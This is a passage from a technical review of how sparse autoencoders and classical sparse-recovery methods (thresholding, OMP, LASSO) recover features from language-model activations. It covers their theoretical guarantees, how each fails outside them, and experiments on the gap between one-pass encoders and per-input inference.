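whatever k is. They also showed that no larger constant works for all k. The two conditions are identical when k is one. For larger k, OMP needs very low distortion over groups of k + 1 atoms, while basis pursuit tolerates moderate distortion over groups of 2k.

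Cai and Zhang's proof uses the difference between the true code and a hypothetical rival with an equal or smaller coefficient sum. The dictionary would map this difference to zero. RIP does not apply to the difference directly because it may involve thousands of atoms, so Cai and Zhang write the part outside the true support as a weighted average of sparse vectors. Applying RIP to these vectors shows that the dictionary cannot map the whole difference to zero, so no such rival exists.

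Their theorem also covers noise, but its bound is loose. With δ at 0.5 and a fitting tolerance equal to the noise, the error in the recovered code can be up to about 12 times the length of the noise. If noise accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, it is 10% as long as the activation, so the bound permits an error about 1.2 times the activation's length. That is enough to lose almost any single feature.

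OMP can regain a guarantee if it takes more steps. Xu (2010), in *A remark about orthogonal matching pursuit algorithm*, states a theorem by Tong Zhang, one case of which allows OMP 30k steps. If the RIP constant of order 31k is at most one third, OMP's squared error in fitting the activation is at most 31 times that of any k-sparse code. Without noise, the true code has zero error, so OMP must too. RIP then implies that the two codes are equal, so the last refit gives every wrongly chosen atom a coefficient of zero. This guarantee does not apply if an auditor stops OMP after k steps.

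### How many dimensions does each kind of recovery need?

For nonlinear recovery of m features, k of them active, compressed sensing needs on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions. For a million features with 100 active, this is 100 × 9.21, or about 920.

The linear formula comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). It is a lower bound on the number of dimensions a model needs so that a separate linear probe can read each feature to within a fixed error. The bound is on the order of (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k). With the same k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, this gives (10,000/4.61) × 9.21, or about 20,000 dimensions.

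The square of k appears because interference accumulates. If k active features may disturb a reading by at most ε in total, each can contribute only about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly √(ln m / d), so keeping the overlap below ε/k requires d to grow with k². Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions avoids this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor. With too few dimensions, some probe overlaps noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so they add up when those features are active together.

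This result limits one-pass encoders even after training. The proof allows the probe directions to differ from the feature directions, so learning W separately from D does not avoid the bound. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a monotonic activation function does not avoid it, so the result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. TopK sets a new threshold for each activation, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

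Both counts may be far too low because the constants were set to one. Garg and colleagues give an explicit construction with random directions whose formula, for a reading error of one half, requires more than two million dimensions in the same example. The reliable conclusion is that one requirement grows in proportion to k and the other roughly in proportion to k².

The figure of 920 applies to basis pursuit, not to every nonlinear method. In a random dictionary, the RIP constant of order k is roughly √(k ln(m/k)/d). Basis pursuit requires this constant to stay below a fixed number, which takes a multiple of k ln(m/k) dimensions. OMP requires it to stay below 1/√(k + 1), which takes about k² ln(m/k). *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* reports the same contrast for dictionaries of randomly sampled waves, and recommends basis pursuit when one dictionary must work for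 every sparse signal and speed is not a concern.

### The guarantees at realistic sizes

Consider a dictionary with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that N atoms in d dimensions can have:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the coherence is at least √(15,616 / (768 × 16,383)), or about 0.035. The coherence guarantee then requires k < ½(1 + 28.4) = 14.7, so it covers at most 14 active features.

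Even 14 is optimistic, because reaching the Welch bound requires every pair of atoms to overlap equally. Random directions have coherence below 0.25 with 99% probability, according to a lemma from Garg and colleagues. The table gives the largest number of active features the guarantees cover at each of these coherence values.

| Method | Coherence 0.035 | Coherence 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| OMP or basis pursuit, any strengths | 14 | 2 |
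| Thresholding, equal strengths | 14 | 2 |
| Thresholding, weakest feature half as strong as the strongest | 7 | 1 |
| Thresholding, weakest feature 0.3 times as strong | 4 | 1 |

The number of active features that the coherence guarantee for basis pursuit can cover grows only with the square root of the dimension. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.016, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features. Covering 100 would take at least 38,000 dimensions. Basis pursuit itself can do much better than this guarantee.

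RIP is harder to test because it applies to every group of atoms, and a large dictionary has far too many groups to check. A standard approximation for random matrices gives a rough upper limit on the number of active features. In this approximation, n random atoms in d dimensions stretch the squared length of some code by a factor of about (1 + √(n/d))². In 768 dimensions, even typical groups of atoms break OMP's condition beyond about 12 active features and the basis pursuit condition beyond about 36. Zhang's condition for 30k steps, where k is the number of active features, fails from k = 2 onwards, because even at k = 2 it needs low distortion over groups of 62 atoms. The true limits are lower because RIP must hold for the worst group as well as typical ones.

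### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

All of these theorems are worst-case results. Their guarantees apply to every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in text. An average-case theorem allows a small fraction of combinations to fail, and can therefore apply to combinations of more features.

Vompa proved such a result for one-step thresholding with random feature directions. For any combination of k features chosen in advance, a number of dimensions proportional to k ln m suffices with high probability, because most of the interference cancels. With 16,384 equally strong features, 768 dimensions and a 99% chance of success, Vompa's formula covers six active features, compared with two in the table. For a million features with 100 active, it requires about 15,000 dimensions. Weak features still require more dimensions, because the number needed grows with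 the inverse square of the weakest feature's relative strength.

Basis pursuit also has an average-case theorem. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) attributes to Tropp a success probability of at least 1 − 2N exp(−1/(8μ²k)). As coherence falls, the number of features this covers grows with 1/μ², rather than with 1/μ as in the worst-case theorem. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions and the lowest possible coherence, the average-case theorem guarantees 99% success for only six active features, while the worst-case theorem covers 14. The average-case theorem covers more features only when coherence falls below about 0.016, which requires a larger model with at least 3,000 dimensions.

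A high average success rate can also hide the failure an auditor cares about most. The probability in Vompa's theorem is over the random choice of directions, but an auditor works with one fixed dictionary. If the encoder fails on a combination of features in that dictionary, it fails every time those features appear together at the same strengths. An encoder could recover the full support on 99% of activations and still miss every instance of a feature that occurs once in 10,000 activations.

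### Why learned dictionaries may satisfy neither

Learned dictionaries can easily break the worst-case conditions, because related features often have similar directions. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example. If even one pair of atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.6, the coherence guarantee holds only for inputs with one active feature. The RIP constant is also at least as large as the cosine similarity of any pair, so a single pair at 0.71 breaks both RIP conditions above for every k, even if neither atom is related to the feature under audit.

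Similarity between directions is also a problem for the average-case theorems, which rely on interference cancelling. Cancellation is plausible when directions are unrelated to which features occur together. But "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions and tend to appear in the same texts, so their overlap adds up. Some analyses, such as Schnass's study of OMP, get the cancellation from random signs in the code, but a standard SAE's codes have no negative values, so their signs can't produce it.

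Real activations also break the assumption of exact sparsity. Tropp points out that if k is smaller than the dimension, almost no vector is an exact combination of k atoms. Tropp proves that, under a condition on the overlaps, OMP's reconstruction error after k steps is at most √(1 + 6k) times the best possible with k atoms. That factor is 11 for 20 atoms, and the bound doesn't limit the number of wrong features.

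The exact recovery condition is the most usable of these tests, because similar atoms elsewhere in the dictionary need not affect it. An auditor can choose a set of features that includes the target, fit every other atom as a combination of that set by least squares, and check whether the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than one for each atom. If they do, OMP and basis pursuit both find the set in a noise-free activation made up of those features, whatever the features' strengths. The check still assumes that the dictionary contains the model's true feature directions.

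A method can still find the right features when these conditions don't hold. Soussen and colleagues call such guarantees "motivational" because they give reason to trust an algorithm's basic approach, although in practice the algorithm works far beyond the range they cover. Proving that it works beyond that range would usually require a probabilistic model of the dictionary or the signals, and the proof would be reliable for real data only to the extent that the model fits the data.

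## How does each method fail outside its guarantee?

Outside the conditions above, the three families fail differently, so a silent feature can mean something different for each. Much of the evidence comes from statistics, where researchers call the same task variable selection. Their observations correspond to the entries of the activation, and their variables to the atoms.

### Thresholding: interference hides some features and imitates others

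A feature's score is its own strength plus a contribution, which can be negative, from every other active feature whose atom overlaps with its own. If d₁ and d₂ have a cosine similarity of −0.5 and are present at strengths 2 and 1, d₂ scores 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and thresholding misses it at every positive threshold. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and Wasserman, 2009) proves that unless the active atoms are mutually perpendicular, some choice of strengths gives a present feature a score of exactly zero, even if every strength must exceed a chosen minimum. With non-negative codes, this can happen only if some of the atoms have negative cosine similarity.

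*On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) points out that thresholding can fail this way even when every active atom is perpendicular to every absent one. OMP succeeds on the example. It first picks d₁, which scores 1.5, and subtracting 1.5d₁ raises the score of d₂ from 0 to 0.75.

Interference also raises the scores of absent atoms. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) gives a formula for random atoms in n dimensions when k features are present at the same strength M. An absent atom's score is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation M√((k − 1)/n). A present feature's score has the same spread around M, so the two sets of scores overlap more as k grows.

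The table applies this formula to 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, with features of strength one. It compares a fixed threshold of 0.7, as in a JumpReLU SAE, with a fixed count of 50, as in a TopK SAE. The last column gives the chance of detecting one additional feature of strength 0.3.

| Features present | Rule | Present features missed | Absent atoms reported | Chance of detecting the weak feature |
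|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Threshold of 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 10 | Top 50 | 0 | 40 | about 40% |
| 50 | Threshold of 0.7 | 6 | 46 | 6% |
| 50 | Top 50 | 11 | 11 | 2% |
| 100 | Threshold of 0.7 | 20 | about 420 | 13% |
| 100 | Top 50 | 64 | 14 | 1% |

When only ten features are present, TopK fills its 40 spare places with whichever atoms score highest by chance, and the weak feature gets one of these places about 40% of the time. When 100 features are present, TopK must leave out at least half of them and almost never selects the weak one. The fixed threshold, by contrast, almost never selects the weak feature when few others are present. With 100 others, it selects the weak feature 13% of the time, but only because interference pushes that feature's score over the threshold, as it does for about 420 absent atoms.

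A TopK latent can drop to zero because other features in the text become stronger, even if its own score has not changed. A JumpReLU latent depends only on its own score, but interference can change that score. A BatchTopK SAE behaves like JumpReLU once developers have converted it to a fixed threshold for use. A trained encoder should make fewer errors than the table shows because it learns W separately, but TopK and JumpReLU would still differ in this way.

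Training can also make a JumpReLU SAE miss weak features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives the training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each active latent. For a feature perpendicular to the others, turning on its latent reduces the error by the square of the feature's strength but adds λ to the loss. The loss is therefore lower with the latent off whenever the feature's strength is below √λ, so even an encoder that minimised the loss perfectly would always miss such a feature.

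Thresholding does worse than the LASSO mostly when some features are weak relative to the rest. *On the support recovery of marginal regression* shows that the two have identical guarantees when all the coefficients are equal and the active variables are independent. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) studies an estimator that keeps the k atoms with the largest absolute projections, which is close to an untrained TopK encoder. At low noise and with random atoms, it needs at most 4/r times as many dimensions as the LASSO, where r is the weakest feature's squared strength divided by the average squared strength. This bound is 4 when all features are equally strong and about 44 when the weakest has 0.3 times the root-mean-square strength.

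One repair is to shortlist atoms with a low threshold, then refit their coefficients by least squares. In examples A and B, a threshold of 0.1 keeps d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the refit returns the true code. But the refit has a unique answer only if the shortlisted atoms are linearly independent, so the list can't be longer than the number of dimensions. In the table's case with 50 features present, a threshold of 0.5 would list about 390 absent atoms and still miss about one present feature. A feature whose score has cancelled to zero would be missed at any threshold.

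Running the LASSO instead avoids this problem but takes far more computation. Genovese and colleagues estimate that, for n dimensions and p atoms, thresholding takes on the order of np operations and computing LASSO codes for every penalty takes on the order of p³ + np². For 768 dimensions and 16,384 atoms, that is about 13 million operations versus 4.6 trillion. In their simulations, the two methods were comparably accurate over a range of settings, and thresholding performed better when the active atoms were nearly linearly dependent.

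### Greedy methods: an early mistake stays in the code

OMP never removes an atom it has added, and strongly overlapping atoms make a wrong choice more likely. Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.95, 0.312, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0.5, 0.866), and the activation is 1.2d₁ + d₂. OMP correctly picks d₁ first. Because d₂ is nearly parallel to d₁, this leaves a residual of only (0, 0.312, 0). d₂ now scores 0.10, while d₃ scores 0.16, so OMP picks d₃ next even though it is not part of the activation.

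Orthogonal least squares (OLS) corrects for this effect. At each step it adds the atom that would reduce the error most after a refit, which is equivalent to dividing each atom's score by the length of its component orthogonal to the atoms already chosen. For d₂ that length is 0.312, so its score rises to 0.31. The score of d₃ stays at 0.16, so OLS picks d₂ and finishes with the right code. Soussen and colleagues give a four-atom example in which OMP can't recover a nearly parallel pair from any mixture of the two, and they prove that OLS has no such unrecoverable pairs.

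OLS takes more computation than OMP because at each step it solves a least-squares problem for every atom not yet chosen, while OMP solves only one. With 16,384 atoms, that is more than 16,000 problems per step, although the usual implementation reduces the work by updating earlier solutions. OLS also makes the same first choice as OMP, so if OMP's first choice is wrong, so is OLS's. In example A, both methods pick d₃ and then d₄.

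First-step errors can also occur in random dictionaries. With the randomly sampled waves that *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* studies, if the number of dimensions is below a constant times k^1.5, there is very likely some k-sparse code on which OMP fails at its first step. For thresholding, the corresponding limit is a constant times k². MP-SAE can make the same kind of error because it also adds atoms without ever removing them.

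The simplest fix is to let OMP take extra steps. In the example with overlapping atoms, the third step adds d₂, and the refit then sets the coefficient of d₃ to zero. Soussen and colleagues call this delayed recovery. But on a noisy activation, the refit would usually leave d₃ with a small nonzero coefficient, and further steps would add atoms that only fit the noise. Extra steps therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms.

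Another repair is a backward step, which deletes the atom whose removal would increase the error least. This can delete a correct atom. In example A, OMP ends with d₁, d₃ and d₄. Removing d₁ raises the squared error to 0.02, compared with 0.28 for d₄ and 0.64 for d₃. A backward step would therefore delete d₁, the only correct atom in the code. Backward steps help only if the forward steps have already found the right atoms.

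CoSaMP (compressive sampling matching pursuit) reselects the whole support in each round. It selects up to 2k atoms onto which the residual has the largest projections, adds them to the current support, refits, and keeps only the k largest coefficients. With k = 2, it recovers examples A and B in one round because d₄ scores exactly zero and isn't selected. If d₄ had scored slightly above zero, CoSaMP would have selected four atoms in three dimensions, and the refit would have had no unique answer. CoSaMP also needs a value for k, but an auditor doesn't know how many features an activation contains.

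Noise adds a minimum strength below which OMP may miss a feature. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *A Sharp Condition for Exact Support Recovery With Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, assume that the noise has length at most ε and that OMP stops once the residual is no longer than ε. Under the RIP condition that suffices without noise, δ < 1/√(k + 1), OMP finds the exact support provided every active coefficient is larger than

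2ε / (1 − δ√(k + 1)).

With 24 active features, each coefficient must be more than four times the length of the noise at δ = 0.1, and more than 40 times at δ = 0.19. Wen and colleagues also prove that OMP can fail when the smallest coefficient is below √(1 − δ) × ε / (1 − δ√(k + 1)), which is 1.9 times the noise length at δ = 0.1, so the requirement is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

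These requirements are hard to meet on real activations. If 24 equally strong features have nearly perpendicular atoms, each coefficient is about a fifth of the activation's length. For the guarantee at δ = 0.1 to apply, noise must make up less than about 0.3% of the activation's squared length. A weaker feature would require even less noise, because OMP may stop before selecting a feature whose contribution to the activation is shorter than ε.

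### Convex methods: shrinkage lets wrong atoms in

The L1 penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so it shrinks even correct coefficients towards zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with a single feature of strength 1. The SAE loss for a coefficient f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE's coefficient is therefore 0.5.

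In example A, shrinkage left part of each true feature unexplained, which let in the false d₃. The same calculation works for any dictionary. If the LASSO uses only the true atoms, all with positive coefficients, the residual's projection onto each true atom is exactly λ. Its projection onto an absent atom is λ(a₁ + … + aₖ), where the a values are the coefficients of the combination of true atoms closest to the absent atom, as in the exact recovery condition. If they add up to more than one, this projection exceeds λ, and adding the absent atom lowers the objective. Changing λ doesn't help because the projection changes in proportion to it.

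In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) call the requirement that this sum stay below one the irrepresentable condition. For codes with mixed signs, the condition multiplies each *a* value by the sign of its feature and requires the absolute value of the total to be below one. The sum is 1.2 in example A, so the LASSO reports d₃ at every penalty small enough to keep both true features. Basis pursuit requires an exact fit, so it leaves no unexplained part for d₃ to fill.

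Zhao and Yu's demonstration closely resembles example A. They built a third, false variable by adding two thirds of each of two true variables and some independent noise. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the LASSO selected the false variable first and kept it at every smaller penalty. When the coefficients were −2 and 3, the two contributions to the sum cancelled and the LASSO could select the right pair. Sign changes can't produce this cancellation in a standard SAE because its codes are never negative.

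They also tested how often the condition holds for random sets of correlated variables. With 256 variables, it held in 19.5% of 1,000 trials when 32 were active and in none when 64 were active. These sets were more strongly correlated than a dictionary of random directions would be, but learned dictionaries also contain related atoms.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives the exact requirements for the LASSO to recover the right signs. Without noise there are two. The irrepresentable condition must hold, with a sum of exactly one also allowed, and λ must be small enough that shrinkage doesn't remove a true feature or reverse its sign. With random Gaussian atoms and enough strength relative to the noise, the LASSO succeeds when the number of dimensions exceeds about

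2k ln(p − k) + k + 1,

where p is the number of atoms, and fails when it is lower. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the limit is 37 active features. The result holds for very large problems, so it is only approximate at this size.

When the irrepresentable condition fails and the noise is symmetric, the LASSO has at most an even chance of finding the right signs, whatever the penalty, according to a theorem that *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2018) attributes to Wainwright. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the overall error in the coefficients can still go to zero while the support stays wrong. The false coefficients then become small, so an analyst can remove them with a threshold, as in example A.

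### False discoveries before half the features are found

Su and colleagues found that the LASSO makes errors even under conditions that seem ideal for it. They recorded when each variable first appeared on the LASSO path, the sequence of codes obtained by gradually lowering the penalty. In one simulation, 200 of 1,000 independent variables were active, with equal, large coefficients. The 1,010 observations outnumbered the variables, and ordinary least squares ranked all 200 active variables first.

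On average over 100 runs, the LASSO found only about 32 of the 200 true variables before it selected a false one. By the time it had found all 200, it had selected between 22 and 54 false variables, depending on the run. Su and colleagues proved that, even without noise, when a fixed fraction of the variables is active, no choice of penalty keeps both misses and false discoveries low, however strong the true variables are.

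A convex encoder can select absent atoms because of an effect called shrinkage noise. While the penalty is large, the residual still contains much of every feature already selected. When many features have been selected, these leftovers add up and can resemble an absent atom more than the features still to be found. A penalty on the number of active atoms avoids this problem and can separate strong features perfectly, but minimising it may take exponentially long. One-step thresholding has a similar problem to the convex encoder, because interference also grows with the number of active features.

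The effect is weaker in very sparse codes. With p = 1,000 variables and n = 1,000 observations, false discoveries came noticeably early only once the number of active features passed n/(2 ln p), about 72. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the same limit is about 40 active features. But a code near the limit is not safe. With 1,000 variables, 250 observations and 18 active features, about 13% of the selected variables were false by the time the LASSO had found every true one. Without noise, it recovered the support perfectly in only 75% of runs. Wainwright's formula requires 267 observations in this case, slightly more than the 250 available.

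### Refitting and reweighting

Refitting keeps the atoms the LASSO chose and recomputes their coefficients by unpenalized least squares. In example A at λ = 0.1, the chosen atoms are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the refit gives (1, 0.8, 0, 0), which restores the true strengths and removes the false alarm. In example B, the LASSO chose only d₁ and d₃, so refitting can't recover d₂, and it raises the coefficient of the false d₃ from 0.353 to 0.412.

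Reweighting runs the LASSO again with a different penalty for each atom, usually inversely proportional to the atom's coefficient from the first run. In example A, the first-run coefficients of d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 0.857, 0.657 and 0.071, so d₃'s penalty is about 12 times d₁'s, and d₃ drops out. *Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models* (2009) notes that this method, the adaptive LASSO, selects the right variables under conditions weaker than the irrepresentable condition. In example B, however, d₂'s first-run coefficient was zero, so its new penalty is infinite and its coefficient stays at zero.

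Both repairs therefore work better against false alarms than against misses. Zhao and Yu describe another option, which is to search for the best subset of the atoms that the LASSO selected. A selection of 20 atoms has about a million subsets, and one of 50 has about 10¹⁵, so a full search is practical only for short lists. This search also can't recover the audited feature if the LASSO left it out.

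### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs as answers to shrinkage

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty show shrinkage, as the LASSO does, even though they don't solve a LASSO problem for each activation. O'Neill and colleagues trace the idea from Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the LASSO to Wright and Sharkey, who found the effect in SAEs in 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that training with the penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions, which scaling the latents back up doesn't fix.

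The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues applies the L1 penalty only to the gate scores, which select the active latents. Separate scores set the latents' sizes, so the penalty no longer pulls the reported sizes towards zero. Because an on/off decision provides no useful gradient for training, they add a second reconstruction made from the gate scores. This raises the computation for each training step by 50%.

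The ordinary L1 SAEs had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents to reconstruct similarly well, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. In a small blinded study, human raters found the latents of both types similarly interpretable.

In a Gated SAE, each latent's two scores use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the encoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. JumpReLU SAEs, also introduced in 2024, usually replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active latents. Both designs correct the size of a coefficient once its latent is active. But they still use one projection and one threshold to decide whether each latent is active, so interference can hide a feature or make an absent one appear present, as in other one-pass encoders.

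Gated SAEs can also end up with many dead latents, which never fire on any input. If a feature's only latent is dead, the encoder can't detect that feature in any text. Wieciech and colleagues trained Gated SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, and in the worst case they reported, 83.5% of the latents were dead. In that same case, their signed variant had almost no dead latents with half as many latents in total, although its advantage was much smaller on the outputs of attention layers. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a different L1 penalty for Gated SAEs that avoids dead latents without the usual step of resetting them during training.

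### L1 and TopK SAEs on the same data

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared L1 and TopK SAEs on activations from a small synthetic model. The model compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 well and dropping the ten least important. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 atoms, with three random seeds per setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

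| SAE | Average active latents | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

At about four active latents, TopK recovered all 22 represented features and L1 about three quarters of them. With denser codes, TopK kept a large advantage in reconstruction but not in recovery. Each feature was present in only 5% of inputs, so an average input contained about one of the 22, and even the sparsest SAEs used about four latents for each one present. The figures for dense codes may be unstable. When Bal retrained TopK under stricter numerical controls, the densest setting recovered 18 of the 22 features and the sparsest again recovered all 22.

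Bal then tested the codes for shrinkage by adjusting only the coefficients to reduce reconstruction error on 5,000 new activations, keeping each SAE's dictionary and active latents fixed. The L1 coefficients rose by 22.5% on average, and the error fell by 91%. The original L1 values were therefore about 18% too low, so an auditor who sets an alarm threshold based on a feature's true strength would miss some cases. The TopK coefficients changed by only 0.05% on average, but the error still fell by 65%, so individual coefficients were inaccurate even though they were not too low overall.

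The recovery scores describe the dictionary's atoms but don't show whether the encoder activates them. When Bal presented each feature alone 500 times, two of the 22 matching atoms in the sparsest TopK SAE never fired, although their absolute cosine similarities were above 0.999. Both atoms pointed almost exactly opposite to their features. The model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, the SAE had learned one atom for each pair, and its non-negative encoder could activate that atom for only one feature in the pair.

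In the densest TopK SAE, 17 of the 22 matching atoms never fired in the original run. After retraining, three of the 18 recovered features had atoms that never fired. A fourth feature's atom failed to fire only when Bal ran the same code on Windows, because its score was so close to the TopK cut-off that a rounding difference could change whether it fired.

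## Can a one-pass encoder match inference done afresh for each input?

A one-pass encoder cannot always match inference done afresh for each input. O'Neill and colleagues proved that if features outnumber dimensions and any two features can be active together, a one-pass encoder must get some codes wrong, leaving a nonzero amortisation gap, even when the dictionary satisfies RIP and a slower method could recover every code.

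### Why one projection is not enough

The three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane show how the proof works. If at most two features are active and their strengths are positive, each activation has only one valid code, so recovery is possible in principle.

A ReLU encoder that projects onto the three atoms recovers a feature exactly when it is the only one active. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero. But if the first two features are active with strengths 1 and 0.5, the scores are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the encoder underestimates the first feature by a quarter and misses the second.

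Learning different encoder weights cannot remove every error. For the first latent to have the right value at every strength of the second feature, its encoder direction must be perpendicular to d₂. The same holds for the third feature and d₃. But d₂ and d₃ span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a zero encoder direction cannot detect d₁.

The general proof applies this argument to N features in M dimensions. If N activations each contain a different single feature, the encoder's scores for them form an N × N matrix. Its rank is at most M, because every score is a projection of an M-dimensional activation. ReLU gives the right code on single features only if the off-diagonal entries are zero or negative. To be right on pairs as well, it needs those entries to be exactly zero, because a negative entry would lower the strength reported for one feature of the pair.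 The matrix would then be diagonal with N nonzero entries, so its rank would be N, which is impossible when N is larger than M.

O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for ReLU, but the argument about pairs also applies to JumpReLU and TopK because, like ReLU, they leave each surviving score unchanged.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out exact recovery of every sparse code, but it does not give the size of the error. By itself, it also does not prove that a one-pass encoder will miss a feature, because an encoder can pick the right features and still get their strengths wrong. In the three-atom example, a TopK encoder that keeps two scores always finds the correct pair when two features are active, because the absent feature scores lowest. The bound from Garg and colleagues is more informative about the size of the error, because it limits how many features a linear probe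 can read to within a fixed error.

The theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those results are local and probabilistic. The proofs assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution. Under those assumptions the encoder finds the right support with high probability, but it may still fail on some codes.

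### Explaining away

Vafaii and colleagues proved a related limit in 2026 for an encoder that reports how likely each feature is to be present. They assume that features are on or off independently and that the activation contains Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom overlaps another atom and is not parallel to it, no encoder that applies a fixed function to one projection can give the correct probability for every activation, whatever the function's shape. For almost every dictionary, this limit applies to all the latents.

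Their example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence of rain, which would explain the wet lawn and make the sprinkler less likely. In the numerical version, rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and doesn't affect the roof. The noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1.05. The table gives the probabilities for a lawn reading of 2.

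| Method | Rain, roof at 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof at 1.5 | Rain, roof at 3 | Sprinkler, roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 29% | 29% | 96% | 3.3% |
| Repeated inference | 23% | 23% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Fitted single projection | 22% | 14% | 96% | 6.4% |

The single projection lowers the sprinkler's probability too early, while the roof reading is still ambiguous, and then not enough when the roof is clearly wet. Repeated inference is not exact either, but it diverged from the exact probabilities by an average of 0.0085 nats, compared with 0.0216 for the single projection.

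The single projection fails because the weight on roof wetness should change with how wet the roof is. When roof wetness is 1.5, rain is uncertain, and a slightly wetter roof lowers the sprinkler's odds about as much as an equal increase in lawn wetness raises them. When roof wetness is 6, rain is almost certain, and a still wetter roof barely changes those odds. A single projection fixes the ratio between the two weights. The fitted encoder's ratio is a compromise, with a negative roof weight 0.36 times the size of the positive lawn weight.

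The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, Gated SAEs whose two scores share a direction, and BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, because whether a latent fires there depends on all the other latents' scores, not on one projection. But unlike explaining away, this competition between latents can remove a weak feature even when its atom is perpendicular to those of the stronger features.

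Vafaii and colleagues also proved that repeated inference is more accurate on average than any single-projection encoder when the features are weak enough relative to the noise. If all atoms have the same length, a length below two standard deviations of the noise is enough. With stronger features, repeated inference can settle on the wrong one of several explanations, and the guarantee may not apply.

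### How large the gap was in experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic 8-dimensional data with 16 features, three of them active at a time. They compared a basic SAE with three alternatives. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, which has an extra hidden layer. The second kept the SAE's dictionary but optimised the code for each input, and the third was classical sparse coding. They scored each method by the mean correlation between each true feature and its matched latent, where 1 is perfect.

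| Known in advance | Methods compared | Accuracy of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | SAE, MLP | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| True dictionary | SAE, MLP, optimised codes | The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimised codes scored highest |
| Neither | SAE, MLP, optimised codes, sparse coding | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others, which were close together |

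The first comparison best isolates the effect of the encoder's form, because both encoders trained directly on the correct answers. The SAE's lower score therefore can't come from a poor dictionary or a misleading training objective. The gap was slightly larger in a bigger version of this test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 features active at a time.

In the last comparison, optimising the codes over the SAE's own dictionary brought little benefit, because better inference can't make up for wrong atoms. The same approach had given the best codes with the true dictionary.

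O'Neill and colleagues also varied the number of features and dimensions, with three or nine features active. Sparse coding beat the SAE in nearly every setting, and its lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. They then made some features much more common and stronger than others, as in real models. Scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when neither the codes nor the dictionary were known, and sparse coding still led, but by less.

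Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that extra dimensions do not close the gap between SAEs and methods that solve each input separately. On their synthetic data, the per-input methods improved sharply once there were enough dimensions, as the theory predicts. SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5, however many dimensions were available. Those SAEs had also learned their own dictionaries, which could have contributed to the gap along with the encoder.

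The gap O'Neill and colleagues measured may not carry over to current SAEs, because they did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders and their synthetic features occurred independently. Their sparse coding method was also basic, and they recovered both the codes and the dictionary considerably better with a standard LASSO solver.

### Interpretability on GPT-2

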